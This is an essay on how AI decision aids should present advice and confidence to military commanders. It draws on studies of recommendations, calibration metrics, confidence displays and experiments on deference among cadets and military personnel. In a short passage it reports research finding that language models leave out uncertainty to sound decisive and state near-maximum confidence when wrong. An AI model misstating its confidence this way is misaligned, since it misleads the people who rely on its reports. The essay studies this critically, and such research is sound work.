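*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested output halfway between telling users what to do and describing the situation. GPT-4o argued for an answer to a law-school admission question without stating it, so readers had to work out which option the argument supported. Readers who had first chosen a different answer followed correct advice 58% of the time, compared with 66% when the model stated its answer, and wrong advice 37% of the time, compared with 56%. Only the drop in following wrong advice was statistically significant.

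The earlier formula for the river crossing, with the same officer, shows when that exchange is worth making.

| | Model states its answer | Model implies its answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy if the model is right 85% of the time | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| Final accuracy if the model is right 60% of the time | 66.2% | 70.1% |

When the model is good, indirect wording leads people to follow less of its good advice, which almost exactly cancels the gain from resisting bad advice. When the model is used against an unfamiliar enemy, indirect wording has a net benefit of nearly four points. An army that can't be sure how accurate its model will be in the next war therefore has some reason to use it. The drawbacks can be large, though. When the same participants estimated the number of beans in a jar, leaving out the model's final figure reduced the share who moved towards helpful advice from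 91% to 67% and nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first attempt.

The best evidence in favour of recommendations comes from emergency medicine. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 trauma clinicians on 12 simulated cases of injured children, with a countdown clock. The clinicians decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had either no AI help, a running summary of the patient's condition from a simulated AI, or the summary followed by a recommendation, which was wrong in a quarter of decisions. The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no AI. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a statistically significant difference.

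The recommendation's advantage over the summary alone was not significant in a direct comparison either. Part of that advantage also appeared before clinicians had seen any recommendation. Those who settled on an answer while the case was still being read out were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% of the time with the summary alone. Some clinicians later corrected a wrong early answer and so dropped out of this count, but there were too few of them to explain the whole gap. The recommendation probably helped less than the headline figure suggests.

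It did little harm, however, because the recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when most clinicians already had a view. Clinicians changed 15 wrong answers to right ones after a correct recommendation, and only two right answers to wrong ones after an incorrect recommendation. One doctor wrote that disagreement with the AI made them stop and think.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people a model's verdict on a factual claim, varied what accompanied it, and asked them whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants found the underlying documents most useful whether the model was right or wrong, though they used them less when the model also wrote an explanation. In an early trial without a time limit, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task. This is encouraging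 for supplying evidence, but every participant also saw a verdict, so the study can't show what happens without one.

A tool that prints "cross at the centre site" above three paragraphs of careful description still tells users what to do. If the recommendation is wrong, the added material does not reliably stop them from following it. In *AI Knows Best? (2025)*, wrong suggestions misled both tutors and lay participants, whether they appeared as labels, written reasoning or highlighted passages. With a wrong label alone, tutors erred 66% of the time and lay participants 76%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making (2026)* reports that in one reasoning task, the model's prediction improved accuracy, while adding an explanation only made people more confident.

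### Whose values the output contains

Besides accuracy, another reason to prefer descriptions is ownership of the decision. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that a decision belongs to a person when it reflects her own value judgements, which she should ideally be able to explain and defend. Ownership differs from accountability, since a commander can be to blame for a crossing that reflects somebody else's priorities.

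A recommendation depends on assumptions about the aim, which means are acceptable and how to weigh losses against gains. "Cross at the centre site" may be based on the assumption that saving three hours is worth ten more casualties. If that assumption affects the outcome and the commander has not knowingly endorsed it, the decision is less her own, even if the model's facts are all correct. On Zeiser's account, she has to know what the model's priorities are, even if she already shares them.

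A model that only describes the situation seems to leave the weighing of options to the user. Zeiser's example is a model that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous. The patient and doctor must still weigh whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. Similarly, a report that the far bank is soft leaves the commander to decide how much risk to accept for speed.

Zeiser himself develops the reply that descriptions contain value judgements too. Somebody chose what the model should detect, which data to train it on and which errors to tolerate. Suppose the tool labels a bank "firm" when it estimates less than a 10% chance that a tank will sink. A designer more concerned about crews would have set the threshold at 2%, and the same bank could then be labelled "soft".

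The choice of which facts to include can slant a description even when every sentence is true. "No enemy seen at the north site" and "no drone has looked at the north site for 14 hours" may both be accurate, but a commander who reads only the first might assume the site is empty. A surgical resident in the trauma experiment worried that a summary could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information".

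The reply shows that descriptions aren't neutral, but they still differ from recommendations. The commander can ask what "firm" means or when a drone last flew over. She would find it much harder to work out from a one-line recommendation how the model weighed hours against casualties. The reply does establish a different danger. A slanted summary can pass for the facts, whereas a recommendation is obviously advice that she can disagree with.

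Zeiser suggests two other ways to leave value judgments to the human. The system can disclose its priorities so that the user can endorse or reject them, or it can let the user set them. For example, a commander could tell a planning model to weigh expected casualties twice as heavily as time. The staff would still have to test whether the instruction changed the model's ranking.

### One output in four forms

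Suppose the brigade's model has bridging times, soil readings and drone reports for the three crossing sites. It could present them in any of these ways.

| Form | What the screen displays | What it leaves to the commander |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | "Centre: bridge in six hours; two of five soil readings soft; enemy guns in range. North: nine hours; bank firm; no enemy seen, last drone pass 14 hours ago. South: approach road washed out; repair time unknown." | Developing plans, setting priorities, comparing and choosing |
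| Option list | "A: bridge at centre. B: bridge at north. C: ferry infantry across at north, then bridge at centre." | Setting priorities, comparing and choosing, or asking for other plans |
| Ranked list | "1: centre. 2: north. 3: ferry at north, then bridge at centre. Ranked by time to get the whole brigade across." | Deciding whether time is the right measure, then choosing |
| Single recommendation | "Cross at the centre site." | Accepting or refusing |

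The description leaves her the most work but also gives her the most information. She can see that the north is poorly observed and send a drone, which nothing in the other three forms would prompt her to do. The description is also the longest form, and would be longer still for twenty sites. The option list saves the staff some work but makes it easy to forget that a fourth plan might exist. How much this matters depends on who selects the options.

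The ranked list is more informative than the single recommendation mainly because it states the measure used to rank the sites. If she cares more about surprise than speed, she can see at once that the ranking isn't based on what matters most to her. If the measure weren't stated, the centre site would still be at the top, but she would have almost as little idea why as with the single recommendation.

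*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice? (2025)* describes another variant, in which a system gives evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one and defending it. Under "bridge at centre", the tool would list the six-hour bridging time in favour and the soft soil and enemy guns against. This fits staff work well, since officers already compare courses of action by their advantages and disadvantages. Someone would still need to check that the model had searched as thoroughly for evidence on one side as on the other.

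People often want a recommendation as well as information. *How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010) summarises research in which Dalal and Bonaccio asked hundreds of students how satisfied they would be with different kinds of advice from a friend. The resulting guidance was that advisers should at least provide information along with their recommendations. Satisfaction is a weak guide to accuracy, but frustrated users may switch to a tool that gives a direct answer.

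A commander using a conversational model can ask for a recommendation without changing tools. Its designers therefore also have to decide how it should respond when a commander reads a careful description of three crossing sites and types "So which one?"

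## How displayed confidence changes reliance

When a commander asks which site to choose, a tool may answer "the centre site" and display "90%" beside it. The figure can help her decide whether to follow the advice, but only if she knows what it refers to and it is roughly accurate.

### Three meanings of confidence

A decision aid's "confidence" may be its test record, a probability for the case at hand, or simply its tone.

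A test record, such as "picked the better site in 85% of 200 past problems", is an average, so it is the same at every river. It helps an army decide whether to buy the tool, and soldiers do take notice of such records (the next section covers how West Point cadets responded to one). But a commander can't use it to decide which of tonight's answers to reject.

With a probability for each case, she knows when to send an engineer to check the bank. If the tool gives the centre site 95% on one night and 55% on another, the check is more useful on the second night.

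The tone of a language model's answer doesn't indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. A model can write "the centre site is clearly the best choice" as easily when the claim is a guess as when it is a certainty. But when the screen shows no other sign of confidence, the reader has only the tone to judge by.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A calibrated system should be correct on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures. Let *p* be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let *y* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

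- The **calibration gap** is the average of *p* − *y*. A positive gap means overconfidence.
- **Expected calibration error** groups answers with similar stated confidence, takes the gap in each group without its sign, and averages the gaps by group size. The result depends somewhat on how the tester draws the groups.
- The **Brier score** is the average of (*p* − *y*)². Lower is better, and a system gets its best expected score by reporting what it really believes.

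A tool that marks 100 answers "90%" and gets 70 right has a calibration gap and an expected calibration error of 0.20, and a Brier score of 0.25. If it had marked them all "70%", the gap and the error would be zero, but the Brier score would still be 0.21, because it also penalises confidence ratings that don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Even perfect calibration may not help a commander much. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to reject. To be useful for that, confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher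 confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

For language models answering factual questions, published scores mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a score of 0.71 that was wrong a quarter of the time. Withholding its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5% also meant withholding 52% of its correct answers. With a score of 0.85, the model still had to withhold about 28% of its correct answers.

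### Pilots with a confidence trend

The best-known evidence for displaying case-by-case confidence is McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, which used the same aircraft-icing problem that Sarter had used to compare status and command displays. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network decision aid to help them detect and handle ice. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

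The pilots with the updated display stalled significantly less often than those given only an overall reliability figure. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, a doctoral dissertation (Price, 2012), the overall figure was 70%, and the updated display covered the current approach and the previous four. Pilots who had only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task and were more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when they were busy.

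Two features of the experiment made the confidence display more likely to help. McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as the system's accurate prediction of its own accuracy, so the pilots had a good signal. A pilot also finds out within moments whether a response to ice is working, while a commander may not learn that she chose the wrong site until the first tanks sink.

The effect on attention is less clear. Pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display added no burden. Price objects that if everyone fails the test, it can't show whether the display added a burden, which seems right.

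### Displays that helped less

A simulated military task gave a more mixed result. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether an enemy target was present. An aid gave its confidence as 75%, 50% or 25%, which matched the share of those images that contained a target. With clear images, the students reported a target in about 18 of 24 images at 75% confidence and about 8 of 24 at 25%.

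The students also raised more false alarms as the aid's displayed confidence rose. On clear images without a target, they reported one 63% of the time when the aid displayed 75%, compared with 36% when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss treat this as a form of automation bias. Some of it is sensible, since a person who knows a target is likely should need less evidence to report one. But a rough calculation from the published averages suggests the students were right about 70% of the time at both 75% and 25% confidence. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always answered "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25%.

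The aid's reputation also mattered when the images were poor. When the aid displayed 75% confidence, students told that it was an advanced expert system reported more targets than those told it was obsolete.

In Price's own experiment, people chose prescription-drug insurance with an aid that showed its confidence in various forms, including numbers, bars, colours and facial expressions. Neither trust nor performance differed between these displays and a condition with no confidence information. Price suggests that extra information can't help people who have no attention left to process it. A staff with forty minutes to plan a crossing may be in that position.

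The format in which confidence is displayed can matter in ways that are hard to predict. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people matched customer emails to standard replies ranked by an AI. Some saw the AI's confidence as decimals and others as traffic lights. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the correct reply second instead of first.

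| AI's scores for its first two replies | Traffic lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow, red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow, yellow | 66% | 88% |

In one email, a red light on the correct reply probably discouraged people from choosing it. In the other, two yellow lights left the choice open, while the decimals still pointed to one reply. Each comparison rests on a single email. Everyone saw a confidence display, so the experiment can't show whether either format was better than none. Markus and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which a confidence percentage had little effect on reliance when people also knew the model's overall accuracy.

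Asking users whether they like or trust a display doesn't establish how it changes their reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* and found that none formally tested whether reliance followed accuracy. In the one study that introduced explicit AI errors, people's stated trust fell more than their reliance did.

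### When the commander disagrees with "90%"

A false confidence figure does most damage when the user disagrees with the advice. Suppose an officer choosing between two sites is right 80% of the time, and the model recommends the other site with "90%" beside it. Assume again that their errors are independent. If *u* is her accuracy and *m* is the model's true accuracy, the chance that the model is right when they disagree is

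*m*(1 − *u*) / [*m*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *m*)].

| | "90%" is true | The model is really right 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer wrong, model right | 18% of decisions | 14% |
| Officer right, model wrong | 8% | 24% |
| They disagree | 26% | 38% |
| Model right when they disagree | 69% | 37% |

If the model's displayed confidence of 90% is accurate, always switching to the model's choice of site raises a user's accuracy from 80% to 90%. If the model is right only 70% of the time, switching lowers the user's accuracy to 70%, even though the screen looks the same.

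Even if the model's displayed "90%" is accurate in general, its chance of being right in this dispute is only 69%, because the officer's disagreement is also evidence. She should therefore switch to the model's answer, but with much less than 90% confidence.

The staff can also use the table to check the model's stated confidence. If "90%" is correct, the officer and the model should disagree in about 26 of 100 decisions. If they disagree in 38, the model's figure or her estimate of her own accuracy is wrong. The staff can count disagreements without knowing which site was better, as long as officers record their choices before seeing the model's. Shared training would make the count harder to interpret because it also reduces disagreement.

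### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The icing aid was built to estimate its own accuracy. But a language model produces text, so a tool's designer has to get a confidence signal out of it, and there are four common ways to do this.

| Signal | How the tool obtains it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | Reads how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or part of one) | Many commercial models don't reveal them; they reflect the choice of words as well as the facts |
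| Stated percentage | Asks the model to write a number | The number is generated text, and often too high |
| Agreement across repeated answers | Asks the same question several times and counts matching answers | Takes extra time and computing; a model can repeat a mistake |
| Hedging phrases | Leaves the model to write "probably" or "I'm not sure" | Models hedge little, and inconsistently |

A confidence percentage stated by the model is the easiest signal to display, but also the easiest to misread. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. The problem is severe in small models, which an army might want to run on a laptop without a network. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to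 nine billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. A measure based on token probabilities separated their right answers from their wrong ones much better.

Larger models do better, though unevenly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, where lower is better. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

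That comparison is a little harsh, because a perfectly calibrated model that always gave 60% confidence would score 0.24, which is also worse than the random guesser. But a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is never above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 shows miscalibration. It was also one of the newest Google models in the test, so a headquarters can't assume that its next model will be better calibrated than its last. Newer models than these are already in use.

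The benchmark included questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On these four-choice questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, the correct figure for a guess. That is encouraging for planning, where the tool may have no information about whether the enemy has mined the far bank. But a request for a crossing plan has no fixed set of answers, so there is no obvious figure to indicate a guess. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised subjects and may change when a supplier updates its model.

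Statements of confidence have a clearer meaning when they reflect agreement across repeated answers. Yona and colleagues propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. Designers can test whether the statements match these definitions without knowing the right answer, which makes the approach suitable for planning. The models in the CSIS nuclear benchmark changed their answers often enough for agreement to be informative. However, agreement does not reveal an error that the model makes every time, such as recommending a road whose bridge has collapsed since the map was made.

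### What readers infer from the wording

Readers respond strongly to hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
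| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages move in steps of four, so each is probably based on about 25 judgements, and small differences mean little. Still, people relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, as often as on "I'm fairly sure". People therefore rely a good deal by default on a model that leaves out its doubts.

Models often leave out expressions of uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research in which models favoured sounding helpful and decisive instead. In another study it describes, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A commander who must get a brigade across a river before morning may well be anxious and in a severe situation.

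*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared the probabilities that three older models assigned to their own answers with the estimates of 301 people, who saw only the models' written explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did, so some of the information in those probabilities was not reaching readers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

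Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording to the internal probability, so that a low-probability answer opened with an expression of doubt, and both gaps narrowed. This is the best evidence that hedging can help, but the result depends on software choosing the hedge from a measured signal. Merely instructing a model to "express uncertainty where appropriate" does not guarantee that its hedges will match its internal probability.

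A more recent experiment is less encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step, or for each word. Participants' accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant difference between groups. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, 73% of the time compared with 67%.

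The scores were part of the problem because the model was often overconfident when it was wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues kept such cases to reflect what current methods produce. The results from Steyvers and Villavicencio are therefore compatible, because people can use a good confidence signal, but displaying a poor one in more detail doesn't improve it. No published experiment seems to have tested how hedged wording affects people using the models released this autumn.

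### Confidence in a whole plan

"Bridge at the centre site: 70%" looks like the figures above but is harder to interpret. The 70% could be the chance that the brigade gets across by morning, the chance that the centre is the best of the three sites, or the share of simulated runs that succeeded. The first two differ because a plan with a 70% chance of success may be the best or the worst one available.

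*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a display that shows fighter pilots an estimate, such as a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, while software flies a dogfight. A tester can score this estimate after 30 seconds because it specifies an event and a deadline. Taylor still found it challenging to compute and thought it would be useful only if it was reliable. An estimate for a crossing plan is harder to score because the event is vaguer, the deadline is longer and there is only one trial. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual calibration measures, which come from tasks with a single correct label, miss much of what happens when a model works through many steps.

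A single confidence figure doesn't show how a plan could fail. Suppose a river crossing depends on six conditions, including a firm bank, trucks that arrive on time and a river that doesn't rise. If each is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is only 53%. In practice they aren't independent, because the same rain softens the bank and raises the river. A model that rates each condition 90% likely may well give the same figure for the whole plan.

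Marusich, Files and colleagues, in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army's research laboratory, suggest breaking uncertainty down by source and by type of problem, such as incomplete, inconsistent or imprecise data. For the brigade, that could produce a display like this:

| Part of the display | Example | What the staff can do |
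| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence per assumption | "Far bank will bear tanks: 60%. Two of five readings soft." | Take more readings |
| Missing data | "No drone over the north site for 14 hours." | Send a drone |
| Conditions that would change the advice | "If the bridge at the centre takes more than eight hours, north ranks first." | Ask the engineers, and watch the clock |

The last row resembles something staffs already do, since US doctrine has them list the information the commander needs for her main decisions. It also reduces the need for a probability, because an engineer can check how long the bridge will take without knowing how confident the model was.

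Marusich and colleagues propose the breakdown but do not test it, and one of Villavicencio's results counts against it. People who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step checked less themselves. They opened the linked sources for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no uncertainty display, and they searched the web less. Seeing the doubts listed may have made them feel that somebody had already done the checking. The brigade's tool would work better if it assigned each doubtful item to a named officer instead of only displaying it.

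Planning tools could also borrow a convention from intelligence staffs. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for intelligence analysis, separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement. Under the directive, likelihood words have set ranges ("likely" means 55% to 80%), and analysts should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Confidence depends on factors such as source quality. An intelligence officer might therefore write: "Enemy guns are likely to cover the centre site. We have low confidence in this assessment, which rests on one report from yesterday."

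If a model gives only "70%", the commander can't tell whether the figure summarises, say, fifty recent observations or rests on almost no information. With fifty observations behind it, she might as well decide now. With almost none, another drone flight could change the answer and may be worth waiting for.

Telling a language model to write in this format would be easy, but "low confidence" would then be generated text like the rest of its output. Ordinary software could instead fill in part of the confidence statement by counting the reports behind each assumption and displaying the age of the newest. An officer can check those figures against the reports, although they don't establish whether the advice is right.

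## Experiments on AI advice with military personnel

Most evidence so far on how people use AI advice comes from civilians. Soldiers could rely on it more or less than civilians do. An officer who has to act quickly may be glad to let a machine decide, but her training for lethal decisions may also lead her to question it more closely than an online volunteer would.

Three recent experiments tested deference to AI advice among American cadets, Israeli military personnel and Australian officer cadets. All three found less deference than older research on automation bias might suggest. However, they measured different things, and none was designed to test a language model that users could question.

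### American cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians. The civilians came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

Both groups did the same task, which was to decide whether an aircraft on the screen was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wingtips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and were told each time whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds for each aircraft, and some of its features were partly or completely hidden. After the participant's first answer, a "team member" offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change that answer.

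The researchers varied whether this team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its identification was right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the advice was right only about half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. Participants had no way of knowing this, but it affects how to interpret all of their behavior.

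In the nine-country survey, people switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often in the harder rounds. A well-tested human persuaded more people than a well-tested algorithm, but among advisers still in testing, the algorithm persuaded more. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may regard even a half-finished algorithm as safer than a half-trained person.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people's chance of switching answers after AI advice varied with their familiarity with AI, measured by an index of knowledge, exposure and experience. The estimated chance was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it more than people who know nothing or a lot. The pattern is plausible but modest, and it rests on few experts, since only 25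 of about 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching also includes moving from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more automation bias.

For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues kept only the civilians who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They then looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft.

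| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, a statistically significant difference. The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to take good advice.

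### What the percentages are percentages of

The 3.9% appears to be a percentage of all easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 such rounds, close to the 516 in the table. Only about half of them contained wrong advice, so the chance that a cadet followed wrong advice when given it was roughly 8% rather than 3.9%.

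The paper's better estimates come from a separate statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice, although the results are almost the same. The model estimates that cadets followed wrong advice that they could check 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

The same denominator makes the figures on correct advice much less informative. About 258 of the cadets' rounds contained correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of them as rejections. But a cadet can reject correct advice only if her first answer was wrong. Even if the cadets had been guessing, only about 129 of those first answers would have been wrong. If they did as well as in practice, about 59 were wrong, and most of the 229 "rejections" were cadets who agreed with the advice and kept their answer.

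The civilians were right less often in practice, so they probably had many more real chances to reject correct advice. The near-identical figures of 44.4% and 45.1% don't establish that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms. They also can't support the paper's further claim that people in both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

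How often people switched is also uncertain. The text gives an overall rate of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, while the summary tables give 14% and 23%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Cadets switched less than civilians in both sets of figures, so the direction of the result holds whichever set is correct.

### Why the cadets did better

One reason may be that the military participants could do the task. Civilians scored 52% in practice, where chance was 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, especially from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. Following the advice would be a mistake here only because this system was also no better than chance.

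Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the general public could reasonably stand in for soldiers on this task because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ. The cadets' 77% is evidence against that assumption.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores in their model, and the difference between the groups remained. This is somewhat reassuring, but a score based on five aircraft is a crude measure of skill. A person who guesses every time still has almost a one-in-five chance of getting at least four right. Adjusting for such a noisy score will remove only part of the effect of skill.

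Cadets may also just be slower to change their minds, which is hard to distinguish from good judgement when the adviser is right half the time. In the summary tables, they switched about 0.6 times as often as civilians. At that ratio, cadets who were no better than civilians at spotting bad advice would have followed it in about 28 of the 516 rounds. The cadets followed it in 20. The comparison is rough, because the tables cover all the rounds and include human advisers, but a difference of eight decisions is weak evidence that cadets were better at spotting bad advice.

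The cadets had also had more exposure to AI, since the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. But the way people treat an algorithm's advice might depend on it. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. American students of the same age, surveyed in the same month, would have been a better comparison group.

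The paper tentatively attributes the result to military education, including West Point's teaching about AI. Cadets scored higher on AI background (0.41 compared with 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), but in the model of wrong advice, AI background did not predict who would follow it. If lessons about AI were protecting the cadets, one would expect people with more AI background to follow wrong advice less often within each group too.

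Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the study's result as good news about training, but the experiment did not train anybody. To test whether training works, the researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen half of the cadets and compare them with the rest. Horowitz was more careful, telling the outlet that training "could be effective" and that cadets are probably not representative of the average military today. The older review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that training did not prevent automation bias, is still more direct evidence about the effect of training.

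### The effect of calling a system well tested

Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. They switched at almost the same rate for AI advisers (6.5%) as for human ones (6.1%). Among the matched civilians, neither description had a significant effect.

Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answers in response to the adviser described as "extensively tested" as they were for the other adviser. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of justified confidence, meaning that the cadets adjusted their trust to the evidence about the system. This is a sensible habit, since testing is usually informative. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to accuracy, and both advisers were wrong equally often.

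If officers react as the cadets did, they will accept more advice from a brigade's planning tool when it is labeled "tested on 200 past river crossings", regardless of how it performed in those tests. An army that trains its officers to respond to test results should therefore make sure that the results are good and apply to the problem at hand. For example, tests on rivers in summer may not show how well the tool would perform on the same rivers in a spring flood.

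### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied a decision much closer to war. They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project page describes the plan as an experimental survey in which people assess target intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. The main question was whether participants would defer more to the AI.

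*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he calls the experiment "a single study with clear limitations".

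Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the gap, and in a sample this large even a small gap could be statistically significant. If the researchers had split the participants evenly between the two experiments and the two sources, each group would have had about 500 people, which could be enough to make a difference of six percentage points in approvals significant. A commander would want to know whether her officers approve 6% or 40% fewer of the targets the AI recommends.

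The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the result as "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Aversion, as the term is used here, requires that people reject an algorithm even where it is more reliable. Approving fewer strikes from an AI could be aversion in this sense, but it could also be a reasonable response to a source people trust a little less.

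For example, suppose an officer thinks that targets from a human analyst are genuine 80% of the time and targets from an AI 70% of the time. She approves a strike only if its expected military benefit outweighs the expected harm to nearby civilians. If few civilians are at risk, she might need to be only 50% sure that the target is genuine, so she approves both. If many are at risk, she might need to be 75% sure, so she approves the analyst's target and refuses the AI's.

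The officer's opinion of the AI is the same in both cases, but the ten-point difference in trust changes her decision only when the stakes are high. If the screen then displays the intelligence behind the AI's target and she raises her estimate to 80%, the difference disappears. This calculation reproduces the pattern of results without assuming an irrational dislike of machines. Whether the officer is making a mistake depends on how often each source is right, which a comparison of approval rates can't show.

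For the same reason, the experiment can't rule out over-reliance on AI. If an AI and a team of analysts each mistakenly proposed 100 civilian houses as targets, an officer who approved 70 of the AI's proposals and 80 of the analysts' would appear averse to the algorithm. She would still have made 70 commission errors on the AI's advice. Researchers can measure those errors only if they know which proposals are wrong, as Kahn and colleagues did with their aircraft.

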